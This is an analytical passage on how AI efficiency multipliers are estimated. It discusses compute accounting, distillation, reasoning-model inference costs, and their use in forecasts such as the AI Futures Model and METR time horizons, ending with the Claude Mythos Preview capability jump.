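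Changes to the optimizer can also preserve the gain. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, added a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training. With it, Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 1.1 without it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the advantage of another optimizer, ADANA, over AdamW grows with scale, reaching a multiplier of about 1.4, while Muon's shrinks.

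Together, these results support a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.4 for models of around a billion parameters. They don't settle whether the multiplier would rise or fall in a training run thousands of times larger.

### Small experiments and released models

Small experiments let researchers change one part of a recipe, keep the data fixed and count every operation. But Patel and Han's largest runs used about one two-millionth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and some techniques have no measurable value at that scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It gave no training gain in a model of 165 million parameters, where memory was not a constraint, but it became important in much larger ones. Other techniques keep large training runs from breaking down. If the old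 recipe cannot be trained at large scale, their multiplier there may be undefined.

Comparisons of released models cover the scale that matters, but they control for very little, because two commercial models usually differ in architecture, data and post-training at once. Companies with the most compute also tend to have the best methods. Ho cites Parker Whitfill's calculation that this correlation could have made the growth rate in the 2024 study up to nine times too high.

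Released models also provide little evidence about whether curves are parallel. One model per recipe gives only one point on each curve, and estimating a slope requires at least two. Statistical studies of many models therefore generally assume that the curves are parallel, so they cannot detect scale dependence even if it is large.

Researchers could narrow the gap between the two kinds of evidence by extending the controlled experiments. They are unlikely to train an LSTM to match a Transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP, since under the fitted curves that would take about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. But one H100 could train an LSTM with 10²⁰ FLOP in about three days at the chip speed assumed earlier for GPT-4.5, or in about a month if the LSTM used the chip a tenth as efficiently. Under the revised curves, a Transformer would match that LSTM with about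 1/90 of the compute. If the Transformer's advantage stopped growing at the largest scale measured so far, the fraction would be closer to 1/29.

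## Which compute is counted

An efficiency multiplier divides by the compute that two models actually used, which can be counted in several ways. The 6ND rule covers one training run. A model's performance may also depend on reinforcement learning, text that another model wrote, or hundreds of earlier experiments, and the model may use a lot of computation on each answer.

### What the usual total leaves out

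The usual total adds pre-training and post-training compute, counting every operation equally. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), an essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains that this total worked reasonably well while pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. It works less well now that developers put more compute into other stages.

Operations in different training stages can have very different effects. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. According to the essay, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 10% to 71%. Leaving out the reinforcement learning compute would overstate the efficiency multiplier by a factor of only 1.2, so most of the improvement counts as efficiency whether or not that compute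 is included. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out would double the multiplier.

The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, counting only pre-training compute gives them all the same total and attributes all their gains over 18 months to efficiency.

Generating synthetic data (training text that a model writes) usually takes less compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much as pre-training, which the essay calls an extreme case. Epoch AI's totals exclude this compute, while the EU's AI Act counts it. Most totals also omit reward models, which developers train to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

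Experiments and unreleased models can use more compute than everything else. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

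If all developers had the same share, counting the experiments would raise both models' compute by the same factor and leave the efficiency multiplier unchanged. But MiniMax's share is 2.4 times OpenAI's, so counting them would raise a MiniMax model's multiplier relative to an OpenAI model by a factor of 2.4. This estimate is rough because the shares measure money instead of FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. There is also no obvious way to divide an experiment's cost among all the models that benefited from it.

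### One model, five totals

DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B, an existing Alibaba model, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The distilled model's training compute depends on how much of this history the analyst includes. The last column below is based on the illustrative assumption that a reference recipe would need 10²⁵ FLOP to match the distilled model.

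| The total includes | Running total (FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the examples | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 13,000 |
| + generating the examples | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9,400 |
| + pre-training Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |
| + training R1 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| + experiments and unreleased models | 3.3–7.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.1–0.3 |

The examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and the first row assumes a single pass through them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and R1 has 37 billion active parameters. Alibaba reports that it trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last row applies the highest and lowest shares from Denain and Wu, treating money and FLOP as interchangeable. Its comparison is fair only if the 10²⁵ FLOP for the reference recipe also includes experiments.

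Epoch AI's database counts the pre-training of any base model that a developer builds on, which gives roughly the figure in the third row. Even the fourth row leaves out some compute, because DeepSeek had trained R1's own base model partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

The narrow totals are reasonable for a company that can download both Qwen2.5 and R1 for free and wants to know how much compute the next step will take. They are almost no use for estimating how much compute it took to create the capability.

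### How distillation works and what it costs

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher", which is usually larger. In the strict sense, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These contain more information than the one token that came next. Developers now also use the word for training on text that the teacher generated, as DeepSeek did with text from R1.

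Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the full cost of the strict version. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token a model reads, it becomes

total FLOP ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher on the student's data, and the third is the teacher's own training. If the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, running it costs more than training the student.

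The group trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. When a teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary pre-training until compute reached a certain level, where ordinary pre-training caught up. That level was higher for larger students. When the total included the teacher's training and the teacher had only one student, ordinary pre-training always gave the better model. Distilling a single model therefore has an efficiency multiplier below one if the teacher's training is counted.

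A company that distils one teacher into several products can divide the teacher's compute among them, and distillation may then take less compute overall. Past a certain point, however, a better teacher produced a worse student because the student could no longer imitate it well. These results concern loss on ordinary text, so they may not apply exactly to teaching a model to reason.

### Why distillation breaks the definition

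Most efficiency gains can be used in two ways. If a better architecture has a multiplier of 10, a developer can reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, or use the same compute to reach a capability that would have required ten times as much compute with the old architecture. Multiplying compute by efficiency to get effective compute relies on the second use.

Distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model. Suppose the best model in the world took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a rival matches it with 10²⁵ FLOP by training on its outputs. The rival's efficiency multiplier is 10. But if the rival spends 10²⁶ FLOP, it won't get the model that the original recipe would produce with 10²⁷ FLOP, because there is no teacher at that level until someone trains one. The multiplier of 10 applies only up to about the teacher's capability, and an analyst who extrapolates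 it further is forecasting models that nobody knows how to train with that little compute.

Distillation can do more than copy a teacher's capabilities. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student outperformed its teacher. Developers can also advance the frontier by using distillation as a starting point for reinforcement learning, or by using an older model to clean and rewrite the training data for a more capable one. Still, a trend that includes both distilled and other models combines the decline in compute needed to copy a capability with the decline in compute needed to reach it first. This is a further reason to exclude distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did.

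### How much compute distillation saves

DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute, according to the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind essay. That is about 33 times less compute. If BERT's own training is also counted, the total is 103% of what BERT used, so there is no saving.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examined evidence from newer models on whether companies, many of them Chinese, with a tenth of the leaders' compute could use distillation to keep up. The most direct evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

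Ho was suspicious of such a large difference between two benchmarks. The results for students of different sizes suggest one reason for it:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
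| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps nearly all of R1's score on MATH but loses over 22 points on GPQA. GPQA depends more on knowledge, and small models have less room to store facts. Reasoning methods for school competition problems seem much easier to pass on to a small model. R1 is also larger than the table suggests, because it has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token.

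*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same family on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled difficulty. Larger students solved harder problems, with diminishing gains from size, but did not systematically use fewer tokens.

Evidence across a broader range of tasks is weaker. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than their full-size counterparts. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though some benchmarks show a larger gap. These cases are hard to combine because savings in tokens,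 parameters and FLOP are different quantities.

Ho guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. He also expects that developers will still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, and notes that the leading companies could keep their best models private. The savings vary so much by task that the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate than "several times".

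### Reasoning models and the cost of answering

Reasoning models outperform their predecessors partly because of extra training and partly because they write much more before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) expresses the combined improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It uses an S-curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models as the reference and compares each reasoning model with its likely base model.

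On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its highest reasoning setting, which corresponds to a compute gain of about 9. Other models and tests gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The estimate could be too low, because better pre-training methods in the newer GPT models make the fitted curve too steep.

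Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effects of reasoning training and thinking time. Ho and Berg assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and found that training and thinking time contributed about equally. Because the factors multiply, a total gain of 10 would split into about 3.2 from each. The training factor may include some thinking time, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the output by another 10 to 20.

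Compute used to answer questions can be mistaken for training efficiency. An analyst who uses the score with extended thinking but counts only training compute gets a multiplier near 10, even though the developer's training methods account for about 3. Letting the model use more tokens could raise the multiplier further without any new training. Mertens and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving reasoning models out of their regression.

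Answering compute can't simply be added to the training total, because training happens once and every question uses more answering compute. Adding them would also require a conversion rate between the two, and published rates differ greatly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that reducing answering compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. By that estimate, ten times more answering compute is equivalent to 10 to 100 times more training compute, well above the factor of 3.2 in the Claude comparison.

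Reinforcement learning may have yet another exchange rate. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more answering compute. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this estimate are thin. Byrnes does not use an exchange rate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and places this kind of training among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

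### Comparing models at the same budget

A fairer method gives both models the same limit on compute for answering, then repeats the comparison at several limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used this method at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment compared three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran with the same software and the same limits, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark.

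Raising the FrontierMath budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased scores by about 12 points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, increased by a similar amount when the budget went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points.

Newer models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On four of the six benchmarks in that analysis, they also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than the later ones. A comparison at a low budget can therefore understate the difference between generations.

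The choice of token budget can have a large effect on a multiplier. Suppose an older model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and gains nothing from more, while a newer one scores 40% with 1 million and 55% with 10 million. If the compute slope is 0.53 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, the effective compute ratio is 7 at the smaller budget and 95 at the larger. The analyst also has to measure the slope at each budget, which may be impossible if the models in the reference family are too old to use 10 million tokens.

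McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gains on those problems varied widely between models. They also counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct, and in half of the runs the model was told after each submission whether it was right. Scores would be lower if only the first submission counted.

Models with equal token budgets can also use different amounts of compute. R1 performs about five times as many operations per token as its 7-billion-parameter student, so the student can generate about five times as many tokens with the same compute. A budget can be used for one long chain of reasoning, many separate attempts followed by a vote, or a search through partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that evaluators should report which method they used, since a single budget figure makes different methods look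 comparable.

Prices are another way to include the cost of answering. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for leading models. That decline reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms, so it is not an efficiency multiplier.

### Estimating compute that developers don't disclose

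For many leading models, outsiders know neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training data. They can still estimate training compute from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. For ImageGPT, an image model, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI multiplies this time by the chip's peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Utilisation in large training runs is typically between 30% and 50%, so this assumption can change the result by a factor of 1.7.

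Reinforcement learning makes the estimate harder, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Suppose a developer divides its chip time equally between pre-training at 25% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%. An analyst who assumes 25% throughout will overestimate total compute by a factor of 1.4.

Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what the training cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would buy 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the chip speed assumed earlier for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, roughly a factor of three either way.

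In the invented example from the start, model B has an efficiency multiplier of 4. If B used three times as much compute as the analyst thought, the multiplier is about 1.3, and if it used a third as much, the multiplier is 12.

The compute figures for both models are usually uncertain. If each has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the interval for their ratio is a factor of 3^√2, or 4.7. The multiplier of 4 could then be between 0.8 and 19. Over two years, that is a yearly efficiency gain of 0.9 to 4.3 times. Over six months, it is a yearly gain of 0.7 to 360 times, a range too wide to be useful. Errors that affect both models equally, such as the same wrong assumption about utilisation, cancel out.

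These problems combine when DeepSeek-R1 is compared with o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, so R1 would have an efficiency multiplier of 10 over o1 on any benchmark where the two score the same. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with relatively little extra compute. But Epoch AI had inferred GPT-4o's compute from its benchmark scores in an analysis of Chinese models' training compute. If the o1 figure relies on that estimate, the multiplier is partly circular. An error of up to threefold in the o1 figure alone would put R1's multiplier anywhere between 3.3 and 30.

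## Use in forecasting AI progress

Forecasters care more about how fast efficiency grows each year than about the difference between any two models. They project how much training compute developers will use, multiply it by the expected gain in efficiency, and estimate what a model with that much effective compute could do.

### From compute to a date

If training compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency grows by a factor e, effective compute grows by g × e. Reaching a capability that needs M times today's effective compute then takes

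years = ln M / (ln g + ln e)

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the target needs 10,000 times today's effective compute:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12× | 3.7 |
| 6× | 24× | 2.9 |
| 10× | 40× | 2.5 |
| 60× | 240× | 1.7 |

The efficiency gains in the first column differ by a factor of 20, but the dates differ by only two years because the formula uses logarithms. M is often harder to estimate than e.

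The multiplier M and the yearly efficiency growth e should also come from the same compute slope. With the average Llama slope, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high is a factor of 520 and efficiency grows 6-fold a year, so at fourfold yearly compute growth another gap of that size would take 2.0 years. The Llama 3.1 slope gives a factor of 6,300 and 20-fold yearly efficiency growth, which also results in 2.0 years. Combining the factor of 6,300 with 6-fold growth would give 2.8 years, and combining 520 with 20-fold growth would give 1.4.

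The slope used to convert capability into compute cancels out of the forecast because it scales the distance to a capability level and the speed of progress toward it equally. While past trends continue, a forecaster could therefore extend the capability trend directly, without converting it to compute. The conversion becomes useful when compute or research effort is about to depart from its trend. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, capability growth would slow by 25% under the Llama 2 slope, which implies a 4-fold yearly efficiency gain, and by 16% under the Llama 3.1 slope, which implies a 20-fold gain.

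Ajeya Cotra's well-known "bioanchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Epoch AI cites an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that this date may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated efficiency growth.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a more elaborate model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

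The model's main measure of capability is effective compute, with present-day training methods as the reference. It splits a company's compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders. The share of tasks that AI can automate follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Automation speeds up research, which raises efficiency and therefore effective compute.

The forecasters still have to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They originally took this from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, changed two of the inputs. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon required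 for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

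Going from a time horizon of one hour to one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes about 11 doublings. If, for example, every doubling takes four months, the increase takes 44 months. If the first takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, it takes 27 months, and if each is 10% longer, it takes 74. The first few doublings look much the same in all three cases, so it is hard to tell from recent data which is right.

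The model treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, while the Llama slopes gave factors between 190 and 6,300. The forecast can still be right, since the forecasters can set the Automated Coder's requirement on the same scale as the larger figure. But combining an effective compute requirement from this model with an efficiency gain measured on the Llama scale would be a mistake, because the two scales differ.

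Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extend that trend to the uplift expected of an Automated Coder. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, one doubling raises uplift to 2 and another raises it to 3.

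Revenue is their other alternative. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the growth of their combined revenue accelerates even if neither company's growth does.

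### How fast efficiency grows

Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Some of them describe different things:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho's 2024 study | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× (95%) | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× (95%) | Mostly pre-training |
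| Aaron Scher, December 2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%) | Catch-up, 2023–2025 |
| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | All training |

The 2024 figure is best read as an estimate of past progress, because its data end before reasoning models and exclude post-training. Scher's range accompanies an overall judgement of 20-fold a year, which also draws on other evidence.

Ho made the 2026 guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, and thought it might change from day to day. In one case study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute in 2020, which implies a lower gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. A constant 10-fold annual gain would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to attribute that much to better algorithms, and thinks better data and scale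 dependence account for much of it. The rate may have risen recently, in which case 10-fold would describe the past few years but badly overstate the gains in earlier ones.

A figure near 10, with a very wide range, seems more defensible than 3 or 60 for projecting the most capable models. The estimate of 3 leaves out post-training, and the estimate of 60 measures how quickly others can reproduce a capability after someone has reached it.

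### Scher and the critic

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It can be measured without a reference curve. Scher did this by combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 13 score thresholds, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that reached it, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time to find the yearly decline.

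One threshold had only one record-setting model. The slopes for the other thresholds ranged from 0.32 to 4.48 orders of magnitude a year (2-fold to 30,000-fold). The median was 1.21 (16-fold), and an average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was 1.76 (about 60-fold).

The extreme slopes come from short periods. The slope of 0.32 is based on two models released five weeks apart, and Scher gave that threshold no weight. The slope of 4.48 begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and ends seven months later. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with much less estimated compute. Training had not become several times more efficient in that week. Leaving out this threshold lowers the weighted average from about 60-fold to 25-fold but barely changes the median.

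Errors in the compute data also bias this method's estimates upwards, because it selects the lowest compute figure at each score. An early version gave an estimate of 200-fold a year, largely because the compute records for two models were wrong.

Comparing two Alibaba models provides a simpler check. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold a year. The newer model reasons at length before answering, so some of its advantage comes from compute used to generate answers. However, the two base models were very close in capability, which suggests that reasoning does not explain the whole reduction in training compute.

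A critic first objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result. Both had reputations for using a lot of compute inefficiently, so catching up with them was easy. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim about Llama, but noted that removing essentially one model had still lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold.

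Other objections held up better. Developers have prepared later models more for benchmarks, and test questions are more likely to have leaked into those models' training data. Reasoning models substitute compute used in answering for compute used in training. Artificial Analysis only estimated some older models' index scores, so the starting points of the lines are uncertain. The critic also saw the wide spread of slopes as a sign that the method was unreliable, but agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up.

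Both then made forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They predicted the least compute with which any model would reach 65 by 29 September 2026:

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² – 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² – 10²⁴ | 13× |

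The date has passed, but checking the forecasts requires a model with a reliable compute figure and a score on the index as it stood in September 2025. Scher expected the index's benchmarks to change, and a score of 65 on a different set would not be equivalent. The two forecasters disagreed more about the method than about the outcome, and their central figures differ by a factor of only 1.6, so the result would do little to show which of them was right.

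### Measuring progress in time

A capability gap can also be expressed as the time that the best models typically take to cover it:

months = 12 × gap in index points ÷ points gained per year

Analysts can also express a capability gap in months, as they do when they estimate how far behind Chinese models are. This avoids having to estimate how much capability improves with compute, but the result depends on the pace of progress, which has changed.

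Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and December 2025. The line fit best with the bend in April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, so an 8-point gap represents about 12 months of progress at the old pace and 6 at the new one. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, effective compute grew about 7-fold a year before the bend and 35-fold a year after it.

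The acceleration is fairly well supported, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for when it began is March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, a line with one bend scored better than a straight line in 80–90% of cases, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra parameters. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would imply that progress keeps speeding up.

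Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures. On three of them, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer at about the same time, so it is unclear from the data which change was responsible.

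Time horizons give forecasters a more concrete scale. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, the 50%-success time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 137 minutes for GPT-5, or 4.7 doublings. The two models are 24 ECI points apart, so each doubling corresponds to about 5 points. A doubling also corresponds to about a 4-fold increase in effective compute using the average Llama slope, or about a 7-fold increase using the AI Futures Model's 10,000-fold step.

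Individual models can be far from this relation. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same ECI as GPT-5, but its time horizon was 289 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4 points below GPT-5 and had a time horizon of 39 minutes, compared with the roughly 80 minutes the relation predicts.

Forecasts also depend on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on software tasks with easily checked results are around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. That is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Two forecasters who agree on effective compute could therefore disagree by more than a year about when AI will manage a month-long project if they have different kinds of project in mind.

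*METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon doubled every four months over 2024–2025, and every three months in 2025 alone. It also argues that capabilities may depend less on training compute than people had believed, because companies found methods, such as reinforcement learning, that improved capabilities with a fraction of the compute. If so, a forecast that ties the time horizon mainly to the growth of training runs will underestimate progress when such methods appear and overestimate it when they run out.

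### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's version of the ECI, often called AECI, includes internal benchmarks. Mythos scored about 161 on it, and Opus 4.6 scored about 153. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses how much faster progress had become.

Anthropic's estimate of how much progress sped up depended on where it put the bend in the trend. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) with the bend at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) with the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6. The larger figure comes almost entirely from one new model over two months.

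The essay multiplies the larger figure by two months to get 8.6 months of normal progress. At one doubling every three months, the time horizon would rise from 12 hours to 87. But an 8-point rise at 15.7 points a year is only 6.1 months of progress, which would raise the time horizon to 49 hours, or to 35 if the doubling time is four months. All three estimates are for the same model and use nearly the same data. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos completed two of the three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours.

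A larger training run could explain the jump without any lasting acceleration. In a later fit, Anthropic put Mythos 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models. If AECI and ECI points are equivalent, and 9 to 11 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, a run with 3.4 to 4.4 times the compute expected from the trend would explain the whole deviation.

There is little evidence about Mythos's training run. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that it used around 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be roughly on the industry's long-term compute trend. That could still have been a large increase for Anthropic, and leaked information described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was only 1 point above the old capability trend. This fits the idea that Mythos stood out because of its size, but Opus 4.7 may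 also have come too soon to benefit from Mythos's help with research.

Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It said it had interviewed the people involved and that AI had not helped them significantly, but it could not publish the details. Some observers suspected that the index overstated the jump, because a company may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. One attempt to convert the AECI scores to the public scale made the jump look smaller, though the essay's writer noticed a possible error in the conversion.

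Staff estimates of AI's help don't settle how much it speeds up research, because there are different ways to convert a productivity gain into a speedup. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about 4 times as productive. Anthropic calculated that research as a whole had sped up less than twofold, and that doubling its pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Greenblatt thought a 4-fold gain would speed progress up by about 1.75 times. If the speedup is the productivity gain raised to some power, that power is about 0.4 for Greenblatt and 0.19 for Anthropic, so the poll result implies a speedup of about 1.75 times by Greenblatt's estimate and 1.3 times by Anthropic's.

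### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November 2026, more models were available to fit, including unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment's figures.

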